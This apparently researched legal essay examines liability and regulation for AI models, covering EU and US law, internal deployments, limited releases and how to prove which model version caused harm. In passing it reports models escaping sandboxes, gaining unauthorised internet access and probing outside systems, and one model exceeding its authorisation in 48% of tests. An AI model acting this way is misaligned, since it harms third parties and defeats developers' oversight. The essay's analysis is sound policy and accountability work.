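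If the company downloaded the weights, it will try to rely on Article 11(1)(g). The user should answer that he is suing the company as the maker of a branded assistant, not as someone who modified B, and that the exemption covers only modifiers. A court might reply that this reading would make the exemption useless to any business that puts its name on its work. But Recital 36 supports the user, because it says a company that puts its name on a product gives the impression of taking responsibility for it.

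The answer matters because the original developer may have its own defence. If the 1985 directive governs the developer's liability for B, and the developer proves that the hazard was undiscoverable on 1 September, it owes the user nothing under that directive. If the company could also rely on the exemption, the user would recover from neither under product liability law, even though the hazard had been public for three months when it injured him.

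## Models used internally or released to a few

The developer of Model M used it internally for 92 days before releasing version A. Product liability law normally applies from the point of sale or release, so anyone M injured in April 2026 would first have to show that the law covers a model nobody outside the company could obtain. The 2001 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Communities in *Veedfald*, which concerned a donor kidney, is the best European authority for such a claim.

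### A product that never left the hospital

On 21 November 1990, Henning Veedfald was due to receive a kidney from his brother at Skejby hospital in Denmark. Before the transplant, staff flushed the kidney with a fluid made for this purpose. The fluid was defective, an artery became blocked, and the kidney was unusable. Another hospital's laboratory had made the fluid, and one local authority owned and managed both hospitals.

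Under the 1985 directive, a producer is not liable if it proves that it did not put the product "into circulation". The authority relied on this exemption, arguing that Veedfald had never intended to buy the fluid and that a product made strictly for internal use had not left the hospitals' "sphere of control". An AI developer could make much the same argument about a model that only its own staff run.

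The Court disagreed. The directive did not define the phrase, so the Court interpreted it in light of the directive's purpose, which is to make producers liable without fault for damage from defective products. It read the exemption narrowly because the list of exemptions is closed and the producer must prove that one applies. This exemption mainly protects a producer when someone else has caused the product to leave the manufacturing process. The Court also accepted that the directive excludes private use and uses contrary to the producer's intention, for example before manufacture is complete. The hospital fit none of these situations, because it had deliberately used its own fluid on a patient's kidney.

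The authority's control over the fluid made no difference, because a patient has to enter the hospital's sphere of control to receive such a product. Nor did it matter whether the hospital had made the fluid or bought it. The authority also argued, unsuccessfully, that taxpayers had paid for the operation. A developer could therefore hardly exempt an internal model on the ground that nobody pays to use it.

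### People who never entered

Suppose the developer of Model M runs a clinic for its staff, and a nurse there uses M to calculate a patient's dose. The patient has entered the company's sphere of control, and the clinic could have bought other software to do the same job. *Veedfald* fits this case closely, provided that the 1985 directive covers software. It also fits the case of a customer who contacts the developer's help desk and gets a dangerous answer that an employee wrote with M's help, even though the customer never enters the building.

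An escaped model can harm people who were never given access to it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI said in July 2026 that its models had escaped their sandbox, an isolated test environment, and compromised parts of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing because they accidentally had internet access.

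If an internal version of M gets out and interferes with a stranger's insulin pump, the developer will say that *Veedfald* depended on the patient's decision to enter the hospital, and that the stranger made no such decision. She can answer that the Court needed that point only to explain why a product that never left the hospital still counted as put into circulation. It would be strange to protect a patient who went to the hospital but not someone the product reached at home.

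The Court's remarks about what the exemption is for offer more help, and the result depends on how M got out:

- If a thief copies the weights and runs them, someone other than the producer has removed the product, so the exemption protects the developer.
- If M breaks out during a test, no other person removed it, because a model is not a person. But the developer did not intend this use and M may have been unfinished, so the exemption probably still applies.
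- If staff give a finished M an ordinary job, such as checking the company's network for security flaws, and it strays into the pump maker's systems, the developer chose to put M to work. A court that reads the exemption strictly should hold the developer liable.

### Products made for the maker's own use

The European Union's 2024 Directive makes the third case easier for the victim. Under Article 4(9), a company that has not placed a product on the market puts it into service by first using it "in the course of a commercial activity", even if it supplies the product to no one else. Under Article 4(10)(c), a company that develops a product for its own use is a manufacturer. The defence in Article 11(1)(a) is available only to a manufacturer that proves it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. A developer whose staff use a model in their daily work can therefore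 be strictly liable, even if the injured person never entered anyone's sphere of control.

But the first use has to be in the Union. If only employees in San Francisco had used the model, the developer could plead the defence against a victim in Berlin, but the defence would probably fail if one employee in Dublin had used it for company business. The Directive doesn't specify where a use takes place when the employee is in Dublin and the server is in California, though the employee's location seems the natural choice.

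A court would also have to separate use from manufacture. A carmaker that crashes a prototype on a test track is still making the car. Similarly, a developer that runs a model only to learn how it behaves is still making the model, while one that relies on code or advice the model produces is using it. Under this distinction, an escape during pure testing would fall outside strict liability, although the model may have fewer safeguards then than at any other stage. The line is less clear in reinforcement learning, because a model may be trained on realistic tasks whose results are also useful to the company.

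This gap closes once staff start using the same model for work. The defence applies only if the developer never put the product into service, so it would not apply if the model later escaped during a test. The developer would probably reply that the escaped checkpoint was a different version from the one its staff used, and therefore a different product.

Even then, only natural persons can claim under the Directive, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. Hugging Face could not have sued, but a person who lost private files in such an attack could.

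Internal use can also make it unclear whether the old or the new law applies. Suppose staff in Dublin had worked with version C from 1 December 2026, six weeks before its release. The developer could argue that it put C into service before 9 December, so the 1985 directive applies. The user would reply that the 2024 Directive covers products placed on the market *or* put into service after 8 December, and that C was placed on the market in January. A court should accept the user's argument, because otherwise a company could choose the older law by first using a model internally, where nobody outside could see it.

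### Negligence in the United States

American strict liability offers less because it requires a sale or another form of distribution, and a developer that keeps a model to itself has not sold or distributed it. The help-desk customer would have the same difficulty, because she received a service and the developer never supplied her with the model.

The injured person would therefore rely mainly on negligence and have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. American law also imposes strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. A claimant could argue that testing a model with advanced hacking skills is such an activity, but courts have kept the category narrow. An injured employee usually can't sue the employer for negligence, because workers' compensation replaces that claim.

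A negligence claim over an escaped model would still have a fair chance of success. After the incidents of July 2026, the developer could hardly argue that an escape was unforeseeable. OpenAI wrote in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable. A claimant could also compare the developer's precautions with those its rivals had adopted. It might be harder to find out which company's model was responsible.

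### A release to selected organisations

A developer can also limit who receives a model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version in June, which the company's Dianne Penn called "deliberately more conservative".

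For most legal purposes, giving a model to a few organisations counts as releasing it. The 2024 Directive sets no minimum number of recipients, so one bank in Frankfurt would be enough. The AI Act's definition of placing a model on the market has no minimum either. In the United States, distribution under the Third Restatement includes products that a company gives away to promote its business, so a free preview could also support a strict liability claim.

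Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy it, or combine it with other programs. The definition excludes access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Giving a model to a laboratory for safety testing therefore does not trigger a transparency report, but giving it to a bank to search the bank's own code for flaws does. Many early customers both use the model and report problems to the developer. A developer that calls such a programme a "research preview" still has to show that evaluation was its primary purpose.

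Releasing a model only to selected customers may also affect how much safety a European court decides people could expect, because Article 7(2)(h) requires the court to consider the needs of the intended users. A professional security team needs less protection from a model that writes working attacks than a teenager does. This argument is much weaker if the customer's use of the model injures a bystander.

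A limited release in April followed by a general release in June also gives a claimant two possible dates. If the June version is a different product, someone injured through the April version must rely on the April date, and the developer cannot cite safeguards it added only in June. If both versions are the same product, the ten-year limit on claims under the EU Directive runs from the April release, unless the changes amount to a substantial modification.

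### What the AI Act requires before release

The AI Act's definitions seem at first to exempt internal models. Article 3(63), as the European Commission quotes it, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Most of the duties fall on the provider, defined as whoever places a general-purpose model on the market, so a developer that never does so is not a provider.

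*Recital 97* of the EU AI Act restates the research exclusion but limits it to models whose "sole purpose" before release is research, development and prototyping. It also exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Under the recital, however, models with systemic risk should "always" be subject to the relevant obligations.

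One can read "always" as cancelling only the exemption for internal processes. The Act would then cover a powerful model that staff use for accounting or programming, but not one that researchers only study. This reading makes no sentence of the recital redundant. It also fits the recital's statement that a model is placed on the market when its provider builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Article 3(11) of the Act defines putting into service to include supply "for own use", so an internal chatbot for staff in Dublin could count as a system put into service.

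The objection is that the articles contain no such duty. Article 3(9) defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it on the Union market, and a company that only uses its own model internally does not supply it to anyone. On the text alone, a developer that never intends to release a model has the stronger case.

The Commission's guidelines help more when the developer intends a release. They count pre-training as the start of a model's lifecycle, so the developer cannot sensibly wait until release day to begin its risk assessment. But if it abandons the release halfway through, it is unclear whether it was ever a provider with legal duties.

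### What California requires

SB 53 was already in force when the developer began to use Model M in March 2026, and it applies even before a model is released. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts to train a model with enough computation, and the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers the development, storage and use of a model as well as its deployment.

For internal models, a large developer's framework has to explain how the company:

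- reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to use a model "extensively internally"
- protects unreleased weights against theft or alteration, including by its own staff
- manages catastrophic risks from internal use, such as a model that gets around human oversight.

The law does not define "extensively". A company could plausibly count daily use by 2,000 engineers as extensive but not use by a team of ten, though its own framework will largely determine what qualifies.

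The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do this every three months unless it tells the Office of another reasonable schedule. The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. Because the duty covers "any assessment", a developer that makes no assessments might not have to send anything. However, it would probably breach its own framework, which must describe how it assesses these risks.

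Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovery, whether or not they have released the model. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. These incidents are narrowly defined. They include loss of control over a model that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably not qualify unless it involved such deception, since nobody seems to have been hurt and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars.

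Because outsiders cannot observe an internal model, employees may be the only people who see a problem. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the law. Large developers must give them an internal channel for anonymous reports and monthly updates on the investigation.

These duties do not entitle anyone to compensation, and only the attorney general can seek the penalties. But the Act preserves all existing rights and remedies, so a person injured by an internal model could sue for negligence and use the developer's failure to follow its own framework as evidence.

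### Should the law reach inside the company?

Starting regulation at release made sense when a model could do little harm from inside a laboratory, but events at OpenAI in 2026 weakened that assumption. In August the company disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models while it strengthened its research environments. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the second pause in three months. A law that applied only from release would not have covered the research model, even though it was dangerous enough for OpenAI to stop work.

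OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 required safeguards during development only for models at its highest risk level. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, organises safeguards around three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass a review before it moves to the next stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published during the September pause, goes further and argues that structured safety documentation should be required before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run.

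Another reason to regulate internal use is that a model can help build its successor without ever reaching a customer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. If duties begin only at release, a company can also postpone them by using its strongest model only internally, which is the wrong incentive if that model is the most dangerous.

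Opponents of applying legal duties to these models can point out that researchers have to run unfinished and sometimes dangerous models to learn how to make them safe. A single training run produces many checkpoints, and assessing each one would overwhelm a safety team with paperwork. If detailed reports about unreleased models leaked, they could also help thieves. And a country that slows its own laboratories may fall behind one that doesn't.

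These are good reasons against a separate duty for every internal version, but they are weaker reasons against duties at a few fixed moments, such as the start of a large training run or the first regular use by staff. Because California's summaries are confidential, they partly address the worry about leaks, but the public cannot judge whether the assessments are any good.

Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would regulate several of those moments. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, give evaluators employee-like access inside the labs, set a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and give the government power over the pace of development. He opposes a general pause. Five months earlier, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed enforcement powers that centred on blocking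 dangerous deployments, although the company also wanted developers to secure their whole development environment.

The speed limit would require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help improve future ones. Anthropic itself has committed to wait only 14 days after the end of training, for each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Häggström (2026) quotes this commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and finds it hopelessly inadequate, comparing it to slowing from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

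A waiting period of any length requires defining what counts as one model. If each round of fine-tuning counts as training, a developer that retrains weekly restarts the wait every week and can never use the model for this research. If only pre-training counts, a developer can add major new abilities later without waiting. Anthropic's wording seems to avoid the first problem by applying only to models that advance the frontier, but the company decides which ones do. The restriction also covers only this research, and staff may use the model for other work from the first day, so the waiting period would do little for someone injured by an internal model.

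In a passage that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei writes that regulation should not weaken existing tort liability, and that companies should answer for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". This is already roughly the American position for internal models. Mowshowitz adds that liability alone is not enough, because the incentives are misaligned. That seems right for a catastrophe, whose cost could exceed everything the company owns.

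Much of the supervision is voluntary for now. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the company's work from inside, and METR also assesses Anthropic. These evaluators can see things that courts and customers cannot, but the companies can stop inviting them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had already questioned in September whether the industry should police itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. This is a serious objection, and it supports writing the useful parts of these arrangements into law.

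### Model M from March to June 2026

The table assumes that M's developer is a large Californian company that planned all along to release M in Europe.

| Rule | 1 March to 31 May 2026 | From 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Follow the framework, protect the weights, summarise internal risk assessments, report critical incidents | Also publish a transparency report |
| AI Act | Risk assessment on the Commission's view, but a developer could dispute that the duty binds before release | All duties of a provider |
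| 1985 directive | Possible strict liability to people who enter the company's sphere of control, if software is a product | Possible strict liability to anyone injured, if software is a product |
| US tort law | Mainly negligence | Negligence and strict product liability |

Some of these duties began before 1 March. The developer should have notified the Commission when it planned the training run. Under SB 53, it should have carried out the review in its framework before letting staff use M extensively. If it followed the default three-month schedule, it also had to send the Office of Emergency Services at least one summary before the release.

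Amodei's waiting period would have restricted M for part of the spring. If training ended on 28 February, Anthropic's 14-day rule would have kept M out of research on more capable models until mid-March. A 90-day rule would have kept it out until 29 May, three days before version A came out.

Suppose the developer's staff had noticed M's hazard in April, before researchers published it in October. If the hazard posed no catastrophic risk, SB 53 would not have required the developer to tell anyone. Their knowledge would still count against the developer in a later American lawsuit, so the user of version B would have good reason to ask for its internal records from that spring.

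## Proving which version acted and how much it differed

The user of version B, injured on 20 January 2027, has to show that B answered him, but his screen probably showed only the name of the business customer's app. Someone who used the developer's own chatbot may have seen only "Model M". A claimant who can't identify the version may lose before anyone discusses the hazard, because the version can determine which directive governs the claim, the date at which knowledge is assessed and which safeguards were available.

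### Records that identify a version

The simplest evidence is a dated model identifier in the request that the app sent to the developer's servers. A business customer that requested a pinned version can usually find the identifier in its own code or logs. If it used an alias, someone also has to show which version the alias pointed to when the request was sent.

An identifier is only a label, so the developer must be able to connect it to particular weights. It can do this with a hash, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash. If the developer recorded the hash of B's weights on 1 September, and an expert computes the same hash from the file the developer hands over two years later, the file is the same. The developer could invent a hash after the event, so it would help if a regulator or another outsider had received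 the hash on the day of release.

The developer needs a log that links each answer to the weights, instructions and filters behind it, because a matching hash doesn't prove that the hashed weights answered a particular user. Afdideh and colleagues propose describing a change by what it alters, such as weights, small added modules, prompts or the documents a model looks up, and by how long it lasts. Their scheme leaves out filters on the model's output, although they accept that regulators may care about them. Claimants will care too, because adding a missing filter is often the easiest safer design to propose.

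Developers need to record which accounts receive a trial version. If a developer gave version C to 2% of users on 5 January and released it officially on 10 January, the release date proves little about which version any one user had between those dates unless the developer kept a list of the accounts in the trial. Ferrario and Hatherley note that two copies of what looks like the same system can also behave differently because their sites have different data or update schedules. They distinguish information that nobody recorded from information that exists but is out of the user's reach. The difference matters because a court can order a company to hand over a log only if the log exists.

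### Detecting a change from outside

Researchers have built tests that detect a change in a hosted model without the provider's help. Any such test can raise a false alarm or miss a real change.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the probabilities that a language model assigns to possible next words to test whether the model has changed. Some services return these probabilities for the most likely words. The researchers repeatedly send the single letter "x" and ask for one token (a word or part of a word) in reply. The probabilities fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, partly because a server processes each request alongside other people's. The researchers therefore average the results from two periods and measure the gap between the averages. They then shuffle the replies between the periods many times. If the shuffled groups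 rarely differ as much as the real ones, something has probably changed.

They tested this on 290 variants of five small open models, made by fine-tuning the models, deleting weights or adding random noise. They measured accuracy as the chance that a test gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would achieve 0.5. Their method achieved 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a test that used 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for one that compared longer passages of text. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents with their method and $332 with the algebra questions.

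The researchers then monitored 189 live services from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with openly published weights, whose users might have expected them to stay the same. The researchers found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services. They asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. A suspected change could therefore be new hardware or software rather than new weights. The method also requires a service that returns probabilities, and only 23% of the services they reached through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, did.

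A provider could also send some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one. *API-TAIL* (2026) presents a test for this that needs only the text of the replies and a copy of the advertised model's weights. The test measures how improbable each reply would be if the advertised model had written it. It then corrects for settings that shift all the replies together and counts the replies that remain very improbable. On 26 honest services, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. When the substitute answered a tenth of 200 requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 experimental settings.

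In one setting, the test never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model family running on its developer's platform. This is a serious weakness for liability cases, where the dispute will often be over whether a version or the one just before it acted.

Even a low false-alarm rate can mislead a court. Suppose one provider in 100 diverts requests, and a test always catches it but raises a false alarm for 6.9% of honest providers. Testing all 100 would produce one true alarm and about seven false ones. An alarm is a good reason to ask for the provider's logs, but it doesn't prove a substitution.

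A dishonest provider can also try to beat the test. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers providers that recognise test questions and treat them differently, or that mix the output of two models at random. Much of this research aims to tell one model from another, and one tool can distinguish 42 versions with over 95% accuracy by asking eight questions. But *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that behaviour can also change while the provider believes it is serving the same model.

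The main obstacle for someone already injured is that a test for change needs a sample from before the change, and nobody can collect one from a version that the developer has switched off. *You've Changed* (2025), which compares samples of text from different dates, proposes that app developers share their samples through community-run "observatories". An observatory that had sampled Model M every day could help show whether the public chatbot changed between 9 and 11 January, even if M's developer had kept nothing. But it couldn't show which version a particular user received during a trial.

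### The identification number for vehicle software

Car regulators already require a label for software. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) governs the approval of vehicles that can receive software updates. Under it, manufacturers use an identifier called an RXSWIN, in which the X stands for the number of another UN regulation. In an example from UL, a product-testing company, the identifier for steering software begins with "RX79", because Regulation 79 covers steering, and continues with the manufacturer's own number for that version. An inspector can read the identifier from the vehicle.

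One car can have several of these identifiers. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156*, which summarises a document on interpreting the amended regulation, a manufacturer that updates cars already on the road must assign an identifier for each approval it assesses during the update. It doesn't need to assign one for a system whose software it doesn't plan to update.

This arrangement links software to a particular safety approval. A new music player shouldn't affect the steering identifier, but an AI model can't be separated into parts as cleanly. A car also carries its software, so an inspector can check the identifier after a crash, whereas the user of a hosted model has only its answers.

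An equivalent for AI would therefore have to identify the whole system and reach the user with each answer. The developer could attach a short code to every answer and keep a register of what each code stands for:

| Part of the system | What the register would record |
|---|---|
| Weights | Hash of the weights and any added modules, and their numerical precision |
| Instructions | The developer's system prompt and the business customer's |
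| Filters and routing | Version and thresholds of each filter, and the rule for choosing a model |
| Tools and documents | What the model could operate or look up |
| Settings | How the system picks words, how long it reasons and what it carries over from earlier steps |
| Distribution | When the combination was in use, and for which trial group |

Somebody also has to decide when a model needs a new identifying code. *Gypscie* (Porto, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives every dataset, model and function a unique identifier and records how it was made. The software lets users decide whether one item is a new version of another. That works for the team that uses it to forecast rain in Rio de Janeiro, but a developer that expects lawsuits shouldn't have the same freedom. The safest rule is to assign a new code after every change, however trivial. A new code wouldn't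 mean that the law treats the result as a new product.

Keeping detailed logs for years raises a fair privacy objection, but the register contains no conversations, so the developer could keep it long after deleting users' chats. A user who had saved the answer and its code could still prove which system produced the answer.

### Disclosure, and records that no longer exist

A disclosure order under Article 9 of the European Union's 2024 Directive covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal" and must be necessary and proportionate. The log entry for one conversation, along with the prompt and filters then in use, should easily qualify, but a demand for the weights of every version probably wouldn't. A court can also make the developer present its evidence in an easily understandable form, which matters if the log is a list of internal codes. The developer can use Article 9 too, for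 example to obtain the rest of the claimant's chat history if it suspects he tricked the model into answering.

The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Under Article 10(2), courts must presume a defect if the defendant withholds evidence, if the product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

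If a user asks an AI agent to sort her holiday photos and it deletes them, she could point to the obvious malfunction to have a defect presumed, without knowing which version deleted them. Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

Missing records are harder to deal with than withheld ones. If the developer deleted the log in February under a routine 30-day policy, it can argue that it withheld nothing because the log was no longer at its disposal. If that argument succeeds, a developer is better off deleting its logs than refusing to hand them over.

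A court can reduce this incentive through Article 10(4), the presumption for claims that are excessively difficult to prove. The article mentions technical complexity only "in particular", so other difficulties can count too, probably including a missing log. But the claimant must still show that the defect or the causal link is likely, perhaps with screenshots, reports from other users or tests of a version that still exists. If the developer deleted the log after learning of the claim, the court would also have good reason to treat the deletion as a failure to disclose.

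None of these presumptions covers which version acted. If nobody can tell whether B or C injured a user, a court can't use Article 10 to presume that it was C, because Article 10 applies only if the 2024 Directive governs the claim. The user would have to prove by ordinary evidence that his product first reached the market after 8 December 2026. If Model M sent an email for him, it must have been C, since B had no agent functions, but either version could have given him a bad answer. The court might infer that he received the app's default version that day and expect the developer to show that he was an exception.

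A developer that still has the version may try to rebut a presumption by rerunning the conversation. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so one harmless answer proves very little. If B gives the dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, 1,000 reruns have a 90% chance of all being harmless. The developer would need about 30,000 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the dangerous answer at least once. It would also have to use the original prompt, filters and settings, which is another reason to keep the register.

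### Measuring whether two versions are the same

Once the parties know which version acted, they may argue about how much it differs from another. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) proposed ways to measure this in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They asked when a modified model has changed enough that the AI Act should treat it as new. The study includes no experiments and doesn't represent the Commission's position. The Joint Research Centre says its experts' work informed the Commission's guidelines, but those guidelines use the amount of computation as the indicator for modifiers.

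One method compares capability profiles. A tester gives each model a level in four broad cognitive domains and adds up the differences:

d = |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂| + |a₃ − b₃| + |a₄ − b₄|

If the levels go from 3, 4, 2 and 5 to 4, 4, 2 and 4, the distance is 2, the sum of the absolute differences. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because it shows gradual change. If four updates each raise a different ability by one level, the sum is 4, but the largest difference is only 1. If a developer reverses an update, the distance from the original returns to zero, which makes sense because the old version is back in use.

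Another method compares the answers themselves. Both models take the same multiple-choice test, and the tester calculates how often they choose the same option. Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the calculation subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the models agree only as much as two independent models with the same accuracy would. The full measure, called CAPA, uses the probability each model assigns to every option, but a simpler form needs only the answers the models chose.

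### Equal averages, different failures

Suppose two versions, X and Y, each answer 100 questions with four options:

| Questions | X answers correctly | Y answers correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 80 on general knowledge | 80 | 80 |
| 10 on history | 0 | 10 |
| 10 on drug doses | 10 | 0 |
| All 100 | 90 | 90 |

X and Y both score 90%, and they choose the same answer to 80 of the 100 questions, so their observed agreement is 0.80. Two independent models with these scores would both be right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and make the same mistake 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓ = 0.33% of the time, so the expected agreement is about 0.813. The similarity score is therefore (0.80 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about −0.07, which means X and Y are no more alike than two independent models. A hospital that switched from X to Y would get a wrong answer to every question about doses.

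A capability profile could miss this change. The tester calculates each level from the share of correct answers at each degree of difficulty, so if the history and dose questions are equally hard, the two versions can have the same profile. Conversely, if a new version answers nearly all the old questions as before but succeeds at a much harder kind of task, its profile would change a lot while its item-by-item score would hardly change.

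Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and because item-by-item results depend heavily on the choice of questions. This is reasonable for deciding whether a regulator needs a new file. In an injury case, however, that dependence helps, because an expert can choose questions about the hazard that hurt the claimant. The expert should also run each version repeatedly on the same questions and compare its answers, because random variation alone will produce some disagreement.

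### Cheaper measures, and their limits

Testing every modified model thoroughly takes time, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider proxies, such as the cost of the modification, its computation, the amount and variety of its data, or the number of weights it changed. No single proxy works for every technique. In their scheme, neither computation nor data measures quantisation, which can change behaviour by storing weights less precisely. Removing a skill from a model is also much easier than adding one, so the same amount of training could destroy an old skill or barely begin to teach a new one.

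Pacchiardi and colleagues propose experiments to test how well each proxy works. For quantisation, researchers would store several models at 8, 6 and 4 bits per weight and measure how much each model's profile changes. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change, a regulator could set its threshold in bits. They leave the choice of threshold for this and every other measure to policymakers.

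They also know of no technique that could guarantee in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model, and they doubt one will appear soon. A claimant could quote this against a developer that says its initial risk assessment foresaw the effects of all later retraining.

For liability, the most important limit of a capability profile is that it covers what a model can do, not what it tends to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and so its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, and they leave measuring tendencies to future work. Two OpenAI models had similar scores on a test of computer use, 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but differed much more in how often they exceeded their authorisation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company gave both models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they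 would go beyond what they were authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards of the released product, attacked or used something beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

### The same weights in a different setup

Comparing weights isn't enough either, because the software around a model can greatly change its performance. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% in an adapted one on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a model into unfamiliar puzzle games without telling it the rules or the goal.

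ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condenses long histories. At the highest reasoning effort, the earlier GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 98.6% in the adapted one. At low effort, its score in the standard setup fell to 17.5%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores.

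A hash of the weights can be identical across runs of one model in different setups. If a developer tests the model in a weak setup and a customer runs it in a strong one, the tests may miss what the model can do in the product people use. A claimant should therefore ask for the setup behind each safety test as well as the result.

### Comparing versions B and C

An expert who has to say how version C differs from B should test the weights and the tools separately. She could run each set of weights with and without C's new tools, 1,000 times in each combination, and count the harmful actions. The following results are invented:

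| | Without the tools | With the tools |
|---|---|---|
| B's weights | 0 | 38 |
| C's weights | 0 | 41 |

On these numbers, nearly all of the new danger comes from the tools, and retraining contributed little or nothing. The user of C could cite this result to argue that the release created a new hazard, which is one of the conditions for a substantial modification. The developer couldn't rebut this by saying that the weights had barely changed, because the product it released in January included the tools.

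The user of B would need a different test, because an answer harmed him rather than an action. The expert should ask B the user's question many times, with and without a filter, and count the dangerous answers in each case.
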